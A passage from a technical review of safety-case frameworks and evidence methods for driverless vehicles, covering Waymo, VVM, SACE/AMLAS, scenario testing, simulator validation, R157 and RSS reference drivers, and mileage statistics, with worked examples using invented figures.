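Waymo's top goal is the absence of unreasonable risk, and it applies to the whole driverless ride-hailing service. This includes dispatching, remote assistance and support for passengers as well as the driving. Favarò and colleagues divide the risk by type of hazard:

- Architectural hazards come from the design of the platform, such as a blind spot caused by where engineers placed the sensors.
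- Behavioural hazards come from how the vehicle drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist.
- In-service operational hazards come from running a service in a complicated world. An intruder might get into a vehicle, for instance.

The categories overlap, and Waymo uses them mainly to organise work between teams. The more distinctive part of the approach concerns acceptance criteria. Waymo judges readiness with several test methods, each with its own criterion, so it needs a way to see whether the criteria together cover everything that matters. For behavioural hazards, Favarò and colleagues place each criterion along five dimensions:

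| Dimension | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Severity potential | From minor to fatal harm |
| Role in the conflict | The vehicle starts it, or responds to somebody else's surprising behaviour |
| Capability | Obeying the rules, avoiding conflicts, or avoiding collisions |
| Condition of the system | Normal or degraded |
| Level of aggregation | Individual events or overall rates |

If the developer of the example service sorted severity into three bands, there would be 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 72 combinations. Simulating thousands of pedestrians stepping out in front of a fully working taxi, and calculating how often it avoided a collision, would cover three of them. These are the combinations, one for each severity band, that concern the overall rate at which a taxi in normal condition avoids collisions when responding to a conflict. The other 69 would need different tests or a reason why they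 don't matter. A taxi that startled pedestrians by creeping into crossings could do well in this test, because the test doesn't include conflicts that the taxi starts.

Waymo sets out its claims in tables, using ordinary language and a standard form. Each main claim is that a criterion is suitable for evaluating part of the expected performance. Its sub-claims include that the criterion is reasonable and that the test method provides credible evidence that the system meets it. For the simulated pedestrians, the developer would have to defend both its choice of criterion and the simulator. This makes it harder to present a pass on an easy test as proof of safety.

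Waymo calls its check on the whole safety case the Case Credibility Assessment. Reviewers work down from the top goal to see whether the criteria are reasonable and form a sound argument. They also work up from the evidence to see whether it is reliable and has enough coverage. Waymo devised the assessment before it had a formal safety case, and used it to decide what a good one would look like.

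Favarò and colleagues call their paper "a methods paper, not a results paper". It doesn't contain the safety case or the numerical targets, so outsiders can judge the method but not how strictly Waymo applies it. The later paper *Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favarò and colleagues, April 2026) explains how to assess the support for each claim, and *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, 2026) proposes criteria for deciding on deployment. Waymo's framework has the strongest record of use of any compared here, because Waymo developed it for a driverless service that was already carrying passengers.

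### The German VVM project

VV Methods (VVM) was a publicly funded German research project on automated driving in cities, coordinated by Bosch and BMW. Its *VV Methods Safety Assurance Position Paper* (2024) makes the absence of unreasonable risk the top claim. The supporting claims cover the product's performance, the process, and why readers should have confidence in both. The argument also includes likely counterarguments and refutes them.

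The project's Risk Management Core is a loop that connects this argument to development. Engineers estimate the actual risk and compare it with the risk that society accepts. If the actual risk is too high, they add safety measures and estimate it again. VVM considers numbers essential, and its position paper states that society expects a safety argument to quantify risk.

Most of the evidence comes from simulated scenarios, with physical tests to confirm the results. The argument therefore includes separate claims about the credibility of the simulation tools. The scenarios come from a model of the ODD, and the project reports a formal proof that it can generate a "sufficiently complete" model.

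Such a proof can cover only the features that engineers chose to describe. A model of a city that left out delivery robots crossing the street could include every combination of its other features and still be incomplete. VVM therefore adds a step in which engineers compare the model with real traffic to look for missing scenarios. That comparison is better evidence of completeness than the proof, although a few months of observation could easily miss a rare event.

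VVM provides its argument as a GSN pattern for companies to adapt. The position paper lists three topics for future work that the developer of a driverless taxi service would need to cover: applying the safety case to concrete ODDs, the role of artificial intelligence in the safety case, and remote operation.

### SACE and AMLAS

The University of York's SACE applies to autonomous systems in general, including medical and domestic ones. Its top claim is that the system is "sufficiently safe throughout its entire operational life", and the argument then treats operation inside and outside the intended conditions separately. Hawkins and colleagues describe eight stages with 31 activities. Most stages have a GSN pattern that the user fills in with the results.

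The central document is the safe operating concept, which specifies how the system must operate to control the identified hazards. For the example service, it might limit a taxi's speed beside parked cars. Engineers turn the concept into safety requirements for the whole vehicle, then for subsystems such as perception.

SACE marks the points in the argument where a reader might reasonably doubt a document. At each one, the developer writes a separate argument for confidence in that document, for example that a list of hazardous scenarios is complete enough.

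SACE does not cover individual components, so for a component that uses machine learning, the developer continues with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems), also from York. An AMLAS argument supports the claim that the component meets the safety requirements set for it. Suppose the developer requires its pedestrian detector to find 99.9% of pedestrians within 40 metres at night. AMLAS would help the developer argue that the trained detector does so. If 99.9% was too low to keep the taxis safe, even a perfect AMLAS argument would not reveal the mistake, because the developer set that figure during the SACE work.

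Hawkins and colleagues leave the definition of "sufficiently safe" to the user. They describe defining it as extremely challenging and assume that an acceptable definition already exists. They also limit SACE to work before deployment, even though the top claim covers the system's whole life. A developer would need another source for the branch of the argument on monitoring and for interactions between cooperating vehicles.

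York first issued SACE in July 2022. The July 2026 version still refers to planned case studies with fuller examples, so the guidance itself contains little evidence of how well the patterns work for a complete vehicle.

### An attempt at a harmonised structure

Loba and colleagues tried to work out what any argument for an automated vehicle should contain. The team came from the Technical University of Braunschweig, the truck maker MAN and the inspection company TÜV SÜD. They derived ten requirements, eight from published literature and two from their experience with people who read safety arguments.

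Three requirements concern the argument's content: managing hazards, covering the whole life cycle, and showing that the organisation has a safety culture. The requirements also call for reasons to trust the developer's account of how it reduces risk. The team used these requirements to divide its argument into product and process arguments, with added parts on context and uncertainty.

The team compared earlier frameworks to find these requirements, several of which can be traced to specific frameworks. Aurora and Open Autonomy both make claims about the company's trustworthiness. Waymo and others distinguish overall statistics from performance in particular situations. The team took most of its line of argument from VVM.

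Loba and colleagues mainly criticize the GSN frameworks, including VVM and Open Autonomy, for not explaining why their arguments are structured as they are. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* makes the same criticism of competing approaches in general. A company needs this explanation when it adapts a framework. For example, if the developer of the example service wants to delete a branch that looks irrelevant, it needs to know what problem the branch was meant to solve. Loba and colleagues also find that companies' published safety reports often imply a line of argument without stating it.

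The requirements are a useful checklist but not an independent test of the frameworks. Two of the team, Marcus Nolte and Nayel Fabian Salem, were also editors of the VVM position paper. Most of the requirements came from what earlier publications had in common, so they probably omit any topic that those publications neglected. The team left a systematic assessment of the published frameworks to later work and acknowledged that the structure of an argument is always partly subjective.

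### Side by side

| Framework | Top claim | First division | Evidence expected | Left to the user | Record of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | The system is safe for a given use and environment | None prescribed | Whatever answers the prompts, plus SPIs | Structure of the argument; acceptable risk | Aurora adapted it; Open Autonomy builds on it |
| ISO/TS 5083 | The vehicle has been developed to achieve safety | Follows the life cycle | Results from design, testing and operation | Acceptance criteria | Exempts systems begun before April 2025 |
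| Aurora | The vehicles are acceptably safe on public roads | Five principles | Product, process and operational records | Choice of claims for each use; all evidence | Aurora's own trucks and cars |
| Open Autonomy | The "autonomous driver" is safe enough in its ODD | Culture, engineering, operation | Documents required by standards, fault trees, SPIs | Acceptance criteria; cybersecurity | No completed case reported |
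| Waymo | The service poses no unreasonable risk | Three types of hazard | Several test methods, each with a criterion | Targets | Waymo's driverless service |
| VVM | No unreasonable risk | Product, process, confidence | Scenario tests, mostly simulated | Application to a concrete ODD | Research project |
| SACE with AMLAS | The system is sufficiently safe for its whole life | Inside and outside the intended conditions | Results of 31 activities, plus evidence on learned components | Meaning of "sufficiently safe"; work after release | Case studies planned |
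| Harmonised structure | No unreasonable risk | Context, process, product, soundness | Overall statistics and results by scenario | Links between the two kinds of criteria | Research project on automated trucks |

The frameworks overlap more in content than their top-level divisions suggest. Suppose low sun makes the example service's taxis miss cyclists, even though nothing has broken. A competent team could find this problem with any of the frameworks, but would classify it differently in each. Aurora would treat it as a failure of proficiency, and Open Autonomy would place it under "Engineer It Right". Waymo could place it under architecture if the choice of sensors caused it, or under behaviour if the taxi should have slowed down. VVM would handle it in the product branch, and SACE would treat it as a hazardous scenario within the intended conditions.

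All the frameworks require the vehicle to stay safe when a fault occurs. Most also include claims about the organisation and about monitoring after release. SACE is the exception and includes neither, because it assumes that the company already has a safety process and its scope ends before operation begins.

The top claims differ in ways that affect what the developer has to prove. The subject of the claim matters more than the choice between "acceptably safe", "safe enough" and "no unreasonable risk", which may mean much the same once somebody sets a criterion. Waymo's top goal covers the service, so if a remote assistant gives a stranded taxi bad advice and the taxi blocks an ambulance, the event counts against that goal. A developer that made Open Autonomy's claim about the "autonomous driver" could conclude that the system did nothing wrong, unless it also wrote claims about the assistants.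 For a driverless taxi company, the service is the better subject, because passengers and other road users bear the risk of the whole operation.

The frameworks also disagree on numbers. VVM considers them necessary, Open Autonomy puts them into fault trees, and ISO/TS 5083 offers them as examples. Waymo combines overall rates with judgements about individual events. Aurora's principles contain no figures. A developer who started from Aurora's structure could add a risk budget, but nothing in the structure would show that one was missing.

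The companies also differ on whether a regulator should require a safety case. In 2021 Waymo proposed to the US government that manufacturers begin by certifying a detailed safety case themselves. Beuse and Lieu oppose any mandate because it could turn honest self-examination into box-ticking. They want every company to share its safety case openly instead. So far, companies have mostly shared only the upper levels. A weak inference like the one about law-abiding drivers in the left-turn example would appear further down, among the claims and evidence that Aurora and Waymo left out of their published frameworks.

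## Evidence from scenarios and driver models

A scenario describes a traffic situation with parameters such as speeds and distances. A developer can simulate it thousands of times, change a single value and repeat the test after every software update. To turn the results into a claim about risk, the developer needs to know how often the situation occurs, how far to trust the simulator and what a good driver would have done.

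### From recorded traffic to a test result

ISO 34502, published in 2022, describes the overall process for evaluating safety with scenarios. According to Cieslik and colleagues, the series it belongs to also covers terminology, a taxonomy for ODDs and tags for sorting scenarios.

The process begins with collecting situations from experts' knowledge, crash records and everyday driving. Most scenario databases cover a limited area and use their own format (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025, *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*). The European project SUNRISE therefore built a common interface for searching several databases at once. A later project, SYNERGIES, is adding measures of how well the selected scenarios cover an operational design domain (ODD).

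Engineers then describe each situation at three levels of detail:

- Functional: a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars.
- Logical: the taxi drives at 20 to 50 km/h, the pedestrian walks at 3 to 8 km/h, and the distance between them is 5 to 40 m.
- Concrete: the taxi drives at 40 km/h, the pedestrian walks at 5 km/h, and the distance is 18 m.

In *Harmonized Approaches for Baseline Creation in Prospective Safety Performance Assessment*, Wimmer, Op den Camp and colleagues distinguish three ways to obtain a concrete test scenario. Engineers can replay a real event unchanged, alter some of its values, or draw new combinations of values from statistical distributions. Replaying stays closest to what happened but is limited to recorded events. Sampling provides as many scenarios as the developer wants, but it can produce combinations that never occur if the distributions ignore how the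 values depend on each other. For example, taxis may already drive more slowly on streets where pedestrians step out at short distances, so sampling speed and distance independently could produce unrealistic combinations of high speed and short distance.

Most of the tests run in simulation. The developer repeats some of them on a track, with a dummy in place of the pedestrian, and also tests the vehicle on public roads.

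Test results are easy to judge for only some requirements. Op den Camp and de Gelder take their examples from UN Regulation No. 157 (R157), which covers automated lane keeping. Its minimum following distance gives every test a clear pass or fail, but its ban on reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions requires an argument about which collisions those are. R157 also requires the system to aim for stable motion within the lane but provides no metric, so the manufacturer describes how the system responds and the authority can make spot checks.

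### Weighting results by exposure

A list of passes and failures doesn't show how much harm the failures would cause. To estimate that, the developer multiplies three quantities for each scenario and adds up the results:

Risk = sum over all scenarios of (exposure × probability of a crash × severity)

Exposure is how often the fleet meets the situation. Driving data can supply it, while simulations supply the probability of a crash and its likely consequences. This table uses invented figures to apply the sum to three situations the example service might meet. Severity is the average number of serious injuries per crash.

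| Situation | Encounters a year | Probability of a crash | Crashes a year | Severity | Serious injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out between parked cars | 6,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Unprotected left turn | 10 million | 1 in 5 million | 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Car ahead brakes hard | 500,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 5.0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| **Total** | | | **8.2** | | **0.66** |

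A pedestrian encounter is a thousand times as likely to end in a crash as a left turn, but left turns cause more crashes because there are so many more of them. The result also depends heavily on the exposure figures. If the survey had missed half of the pedestrians, the true total would be 1.02 serious injuries a year, even with the same simulation results.

Weighting also matters within a scenario, because engineers deliberately test the difficult variants. Suppose 1% of real encounters with pedestrians are hard, and engineers simulate 1,000 hard encounters and 1,000 ordinary ones. The taxi crashes in 20 of the hard encounters and none of the ordinary ones. The crude crash rate is 20 in 2,000, or 1%, but the weighted rate is 1% of 2%, or 1 in 5,000, as in the table.

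The 1,000 ordinary tests are also too few. With no crashes in 1,000 tests, the developer can be 95% confident only that their crash rate is below about 0.3%. Nearly all real encounters are ordinary, so at that rate they could cause almost fifteen times as many crashes as the hard ones. Op den Camp and de Gelder advise testing common scenarios as well as challenging ones.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. They point out that a test campaign that selects scenarios to expose failures doesn't directly show how often those failures would happen in service. To show that, the developer needs a sampling argument, which explains how the tested cases represent the traffic the vehicles will meet.

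### What coverage can mean

The risk sum includes only the scenarios on the list, so a missing scenario counts as zero risk and makes the service look safer than it is. The developer therefore has to argue that the list covers enough of the ODD.

Under the European Commission's proposed UN guidance, no single measure of coverage is enough, and manufacturers may also consider how the measures depend on each other, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Those dependencies matter because a developer could test night driving, heavy rain, cyclists and right of way without testing a cyclist who has right of way on a rainy night. There are far too many combinations to test them all.

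Comparing a scenario list with crash records can also reveal a common type of crash that the list leaves out. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* includes coverage results for its traffic scenarios, separately for general vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. But crash records mostly describe how human drivers fail, and an ADS may fail in situations that people handle without noticing, such as driving past a bus with a picture of a pedestrian on its side.

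The system's own behaviour also affects which scenarios matter. Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren, in *Complementary Discussion for Challenge Classification*, point out that an ADS might avoid a scenario's starting state, which makes the test result irrelevant. If a test starts with the taxi passing parked cars at 50 km/h, but the taxi would always have slowed to 30 km/h by then, a crash in that test reveals little about the service. Missing scenarios are harder to notice than irrelevant ones. A taxi that brakes for no visible reason creates situations that are rare in recordings of human driving, so a scenario list built from those recordings may leave them out.

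### Searching for triggering conditions

ISO 21448 describes a repeated process for finding and addressing triggering conditions, such as low sun. Engineers identify a condition, evaluate the risk, improve the system or restrict its use, and then evaluate the risk again.

One way to search for scenarios is to start from how each sensor works. A camera, for example, needs enough light from an object to reach the lens and enough contrast to separate the object from its background. Engineers can list what could prevent either, such as a dirty lens, glare from a wet road or a dark coat against a dark wall. An annex to the Japanese framework takes this approach, with models of the principles behind perception disturbances and scenarios for evaluating them.

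Driving data can reveal conditions that engineers didn't think of. If the lidar detects a pedestrian and the camera doesn't, the developer can collect many such cases and look for what they have in common. Fog can affect both sensors at once, so the developer also needs an independent record, such as labels that people add by hand.

A third way is to let an algorithm search the simulator for failures. *ScenePilot* (2026) looks for scenarios in which a collision is physically avoidable but the driving system fails to avoid it. This restriction is useful because an unrestricted search can keep finding crashes that nobody could prevent, such as a car swerving into the taxi from one metre away. The failures give engineers specific problems to investigate, but somebody still has to estimate how often similar scenarios occur on real streets.

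None of these methods shows that the search is complete, but the developer can estimate how often the taxis will meet something new. Suppose it sorts one million recorded encounters into kinds, and 50 of the kinds appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, then gives a probability of about 50 in a million that the next encounter will be of a new kind. If the example service has 20 million encounters a year, about 1,000 would be of a new kind. If one in 1,000 of those caused a serious injury, they would add one serious injury a year, more than the three situations in the table combined.

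The estimate depends on how finely engineers sort the encounters, and it holds only if future traffic resembles the recordings. It also does not measure how the taxis would behave in new encounters. So a developer can claim low risk in the scenarios it has tested and a low rate of unfamiliar ones, but it needs a separate argument for how the taxis respond to unfamiliar scenarios, for instance by slowing down when their sensors disagree.

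### When to trust a simulator

Lambertenghi and colleagues explain that simulator tests can hide failures and create false confidence when driving is easier in the simulator than in reality. When it is harder, the tests can raise false alarms, and engineers spend time fixing problems that don't exist.

The most direct check is to run matching tests in the simulator and on a track. The review recommends reporting all four possible combinations of results, because a single agreement rate can hide the one that matters most. In this invented example of 200 paired tests, the two agree 94% of the time:

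| | Passes on the track | Fails on the track |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes in simulation** | 180 | 8 |
| **Fails in simulation** | 4 | 8 |

But the car failed 16 times on the track, and the simulator missed half of those failures, so a developer could not rely on it to find dangerous behaviour. Agreement is also easier to achieve in routine situations than in close calls, so the review advises reporting agreement separately for each.

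A simulator can be realistic in one respect and unrealistic in another. Lambertenghi and colleagues examine six parts of a test set-up: the road and its conditions, the other road users, the sensor input, the vehicle's estimate of its position, the physical response of the car, and the computer and software that control it. A test can combine real and simulated parts, such as a real car reacting to virtual traffic. Replaying real sensor recordings gives good evidence about detection, but a recording can't show how a cyclist would have reacted if the taxi had braked. If the developer gives the planning software perfect information about every road user, the test doesn't show how the software handles detection errors.

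Running a simulation more times makes the result more precise, but it doesn't correct a wrong model. If simulated pedestrians always stop when a car approaches, a billion runs will not include one who keeps walking. A second simulator may help, but the two can agree and still both be wrong, especially if they share a mistaken assumption.

*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), a paper on simulated rain, reduces a simulation's credibility to whether the gap between simulated and real conditions can be measured and whether that gap affects the test's conclusions. Slightly unrealistic raindrops may not matter if the taxi detects the same pedestrians at the same distances as in real rain. But a small error in braking delay could change the result of a test in which the taxi stops half a metre from a pedestrian.

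Researchers have worked more on reducing the gap than on tracing its effects. Of the 235 studies in the review, 179 try to reduce it. Only 61 use more than one of four kinds of measure (sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes), and even these don't necessarily show whether an error in one changes the result in another. Eighty-nine studies tested no vehicle or driving function. The studies are also hard for outsiders to check, because 80% report no public code, data or other test material.

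The best quantitative result on predicting real driving comes from Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, a study led by the chip company NVIDIA. They reconstructed real drives in a simulator, so that each had a simulated twin, and measured the same quantity in both. With *n* pairs and *k* extra simulated runs, their estimate of average real-world performance is:

estimate = average of (*F* − *βG*) over the pairs + average of *βG* over the extra runs

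Here *F* is the real measurement, *G* is the simulated one, and *β* sets how much weight the simulation receives. The pairs correct the simulator's average error, while the extra runs make the estimate more precise. With the best choice of *β*, the variance falls to this fraction of what the real drives alone would give, where *ρ* is the correlation between real and simulated results:

1 − *ρ*² × *k* / (*k* + *n*)

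The team had 138 drives through intersections that were each paired with a simulation, and 781 extra drives that were only simulated. For the closest distance to another vehicle, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, and using the simulations reduced the variance of the estimate by 82.9%. Without the simulator, the team would have needed about 807 real drives for the same precision. In a separate experiment with a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07, and adding the raw simulation results barely helped.

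This is a sound way to use an imperfect simulator, because a poor match produces a small gain instead of a false result. However, the method assumes that both sets of drives are random samples of the traffic in question. It also estimates averages, and a simulator that predicts the average distance to other cars very well could still be wrong about the one encounter in 100,000 that ends in a crash. Luo and colleagues leave such rare outcomes to future work.

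Regulators mostly ask manufacturers to explain their simulation tools. A proposed June 2026 amendment to the UN global technical regulation would require them to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers also have to revisit that document whenever the tools or the vehicle change, because a new camera or an updated rain model could invalidate an earlier comparison of simulation with track tests.

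### The reference drivers in R157

Some collisions are unavoidable, so a crash in a simulation isn't always a failure. R157 offers two mathematical models of a competent and careful driver as guidance on which collisions are preventable. Both cover three motorway situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower one, or the car ahead brakes. If the model avoids the collision, the ADS should avoid it too.

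Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, describe how the first model, which came from Japan, responds to a cut-in:

1. The other car moves more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane.
2. The model takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. It brakes only if the cars would collide in less than 2 seconds at their current speeds.
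4. Its braking takes 0.6 seconds to build up to 7.6 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop.

Suppose the driver in the R157 model is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when a car travelling at 10 m/s starts to cut in. The gap shrinks by 11.5 m before the driver brakes and by about another 9.5 m while the driver slows to the other car's speed, so the driver avoids a collision only if the gap was more than about 21 m at the start. A driver who reacted half a second sooner would need only about 16 m. If an ADS crashed after a car cut in 18 m ahead, the crash would count as unavoidable under the R157 model, even though the quicker driver would have avoided it.

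The second model is the Fuzzy Safety Model, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). It can brake gently before a situation becomes an emergency. It first checks whether the other car is ahead and moving towards its lane, then rates the danger from 0 to 1 and brakes in proportion. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists values for the model, including a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking of 4 m/s² and maximum braking of 6 m/s².

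If both cars travel at 15 m/s, these values give a danger rating of 0 for gaps above about 27 m and 1 for gaps below about 16 m. At a gap of 20 m the rating is about 0.64, so the model brakes at 2.6 m/s², which is 64% of the comfortable level. A second rating, for imminent collisions, can raise the braking to the maximum.

### Testing the reference drivers against people

Olleja and colleagues found no earlier study that had tested these models on real crashes or near-crashes. They took 38 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each, a slower car cut in abruptly and the driver braked in time. The team reconstructed the movements of both cars and replaced the human driver with each model in turn.

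| Compared with the human driver | First R157 model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, without a crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not respond | 4 | 0 |

The first model would classify three of these events as unpreventable, although ordinary volunteers avoided a crash in all of them. An approval authority that relied on this model could excuse an ADS for crashes that people avoid. The Fuzzy Safety Model usually braked much earlier than the drivers, and the team suggests that it may be too sensitive to sideways movements. It would set a stricter standard, but an ADS that matched it might brake for cars that are only drifting within their lane.

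The sample favours the human drivers, because the driver avoided a crash in every near-crash. The team also excluded drivers who were distracted or who steered away instead of braking. The model's three crashes in 38 events therefore don't show that it is worse than a typical attentive driver. Its braking is stronger evidence, since it braked later than the human or not at all in 31 of the 38 events.

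*Improvement of Collision Avoidance in Cut-In Maneuvers Using Time-to-Collision Metrics* (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. It compared several models in simulated cut-ins and described the competent and careful driver model as highly cautious, often braking early even when the two cars' speeds were similar. The two studies may disagree partly because Olleja and colleagues studied only abrupt cut-ins. Their study is the better guide to how people drive because it compares the models with real drivers, while the other paper compares them mainly with each other and with a model of its own. A developer who read only one of the two could misjudge how strict R157 is.

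### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Intel's subsidiary Mobileye published in 2017, turns rules for careful driving into formulas rather than imitating a human driver. The rules include not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is poor. If every vehicle followed them, there should be no collisions.

The best-known formula gives the minimum distance to the car ahead. Ciuffo, Mattas and Galassi (2020), in *Safety assurance of automated driving systems*, a JRC presentation, set it out in a form equivalent to this:

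*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)

The following car travels at speed *v* and the car ahead at speed *u*. The formula is based on a bad case in which the car ahead suddenly brakes at rate *B*, while the following car keeps accelerating at rate *a* during its response time *t* and then brakes at rate *b*. The first two terms are the distance the following car covers before braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car ahead.

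Suppose a taxi follows another car, both at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds, the taxi may accelerate at 2 m/s², it brakes at 4 m/s², and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s²:

*d* = 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1 ≈ 25.7 m

If the developer assumes instead that the taxi brakes at 6 m/s², the third term falls to 21.3 and the minimum distance to about 15.0 m. A taxi following 20 m behind the other car breaks the rule under the first assumption but obeys it under the second, even though its driving is the same. The response time matters just as much, since using 1 second, the value the JRC used in its own simulations, raises the first distance to about 38 m.

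A claim that a taxi complies with RSS means little without the parameters and the reasons for choosing them. To assume braking at 6 m/s², the developer of the example service would need evidence that a fully loaded taxi with worn tyres can brake that hard on a wet street. Otherwise the taxi would have to increase its following distance in the rain.

RSS distances are deliberately conservative because they are based on worst-case assumptions about the car ahead. *ScenePilot* calls this desirable on the road but unhelpful when searching for failures, so it uses a version closer to the physical limits. RSS guarantees that a vehicle obeying its rules won't be responsible for an accident, but the guarantee excludes sensor failures. If the taxi doesn't detect the car ahead, it can't use the formula to keep a safe distance.

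The basic distances also assume that vehicles travel in lanes. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) notes that this assumption isn't enough at intersections and roundabouts, where the calculation has to consider the other vehicles' paths. This limitation affects the example service more than a motorway system, because its taxis make unprotected left turns all day.

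In 2020, before R157 took its present form, the JRC compared RSS with the Japanese driver model in simulated cut-ins. In one test, the automated car travelled at 60 km/h and the other car was 50 km/h slower. RSS avoided many more of the collisions, so it would have been a much stricter benchmark for an ADS. But in a few cases the RSS car braked and crashed, while the Japanese model avoided a collision because it failed to slow down and the other car ended up behind it. Ciuffo and colleagues therefore proposed calling a collision unpreventable only if both models crashed. This is sensible because a developer then can't use one model's weaknesses to excuse a crash. They also warned, more than four years before the SHRP2 comparison appeared, that the Japanese model had not been properly validated.

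### Waymo's reference driver

Waymo built its own reference driver, NIEON, which represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) uses it in scenarios where someone else creates the danger and the Waymo vehicle has to respond. The acceptance criterion compares the vehicle with NIEON on all collisions and on those that cause injury.

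NIEON's response time varies with how quickly the conflict develops. Waymo fitted it to the response times of human drivers who were looking at the road. NIEON responds faster to a pedestrian who runs into the road than to a car that gradually drifts out of its lane. This addresses one weakness that Olleja and colleagues found in the R157 models, which don't properly reflect how urgent a situation is. Waymo can also make the test stricter by giving NIEON a shorter response time, so an assessor would need to know which setting Waymo used and why.

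Waymo's best-known result with NIEON is from 2022, and the company has since replaced the software it tested. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with either NIEON or its own system in place of the driver who had to respond to the danger. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's system avoided 75% and reduced the risk by 93%.

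Both results are far better than those of the real drivers, but the sample contains only crashes that those drivers failed to avoid, so almost any attentive driver would look good. The comparison between NIEON and Waymo's system is fairer because both faced the same crashes. However, they differed by one crash in eight in a small sample, and Waymo supplied the reference driver, the reconstructions and the simulator. The study also leaves out crashes that an automated vehicle might cause and a person would not.

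### Beyond simple encounters

Most of these models describe situations simpler than a busy street. *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) criticises the competent and careful driver model and RSS for handling interactions involving only one to three road users. It proposes learning a reference driver from large-scale recordings of people driving in the same ODD. Such a model could cover a crossing with six cyclists and a bus, but it would learn people's bad habits unless someone chose which drivers to include. An approval authority would also find it harder to inspect than a rule with four numbers.

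Op den Camp and de Gelder describe another approach, in which trained assessors ride with drivers and record their opinion of the driving. Engineers then use those opinions to set acceptable ranges for measurable quantities, such as the distance to the car ahead. So far the method has a proof of concept for following another car on a motorway. Extending it to the range of situations, countries and driving cultures in Europe would take far more assessors and hours of driving.

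## Evidence from miles, crashes and near-crashes

Real traffic includes situations that nobody thought to simulate. But deaths are so rare that even a developer with a large fleet would need many years to measure how often its vehicles cause them. Injury crashes are common enough to measure much sooner, and one operator, Waymo, has now recorded enough of them for a detailed comparison with human drivers.

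### How far a fleet has to drive

Suppose deaths happen independently of each other, at a constant rate of *λ* per kilometre. The number of deaths over a distance *d* then follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of having none is exp(−*λd*). If a fleet has had no deaths, the developer can calculate the highest rate that would still give a 5% chance of such a record:

exp(−*λd*) = 0.05, so *λ* = ln(20) / *d* ≈ 3 / *d*

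If a service drives n kilometres without a death, the 95% upper bound on its death rate is about 3/n deaths per kilometre. The example service's limit, taken from the EU's indicative figure, is 4 deaths per billion kilometres. To show that its rate is below that, the service would have to drive 3 / (4 × 10⁻⁹) = 750 million km without a death, which would take 15 years. After a first year without deaths, the bound would still be 60 per billion kilometres, 15 times the limit.

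Each death adds to the distance required:

| Deaths so far | Upper bound on the rate | Distance needed to show a rate below the limit | Years for the example service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / *d* | 750 million km | 15 |
| 1 | 4.7 / *d* | 1.19 billion km | 24 |
| 2 | 6.3 / *d* | 1.57 billion km | 31 |
| 3 | 7.8 / *d* | 1.94 billion km | 39 |

If the first death came at the end of the fifteenth year, the bound would rise from 4.0 to 6.3 per billion kilometres, and the service would need almost nine more years without another death to bring it back down to 4.0. Even a service whose true rate was half the limit would have only a 22% chance of getting through 15 years without a death.

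*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, made this argument well known. The US road death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles did no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show before release that a system was safe enough in terms of deaths. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could be enough for injuries.

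The required distance also depends on the confidence level demanded. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components. At that level, the distance would fall from 275 million miles to about 64 million, but a system more dangerous than human drivers would be much more likely to pass.

### Counting evidence from before launch

A Bayesian analysis includes what the developer learned before launch, which the Poisson bound leaves out. The developer first expresses this knowledge as a probability distribution over possible death rates, then updates that distribution with the driving record.

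One simple choice is an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/*b*. After a distance *d* without a death, the 95% bound is about 3 / (*b* + *d*), so the earlier evidence counts as much as *b* kilometres of driving without a death. If simulations and track tests persuade the developer of the example service to start with a mean of 2 deaths per billion kilometres, *b* is 500 million km, and the service would need only another 250 million km without a death, which would take five years. For an assessor who started with a mean of 20 per billion, *b* would be only 50 million km, and the driving would take 14 years.

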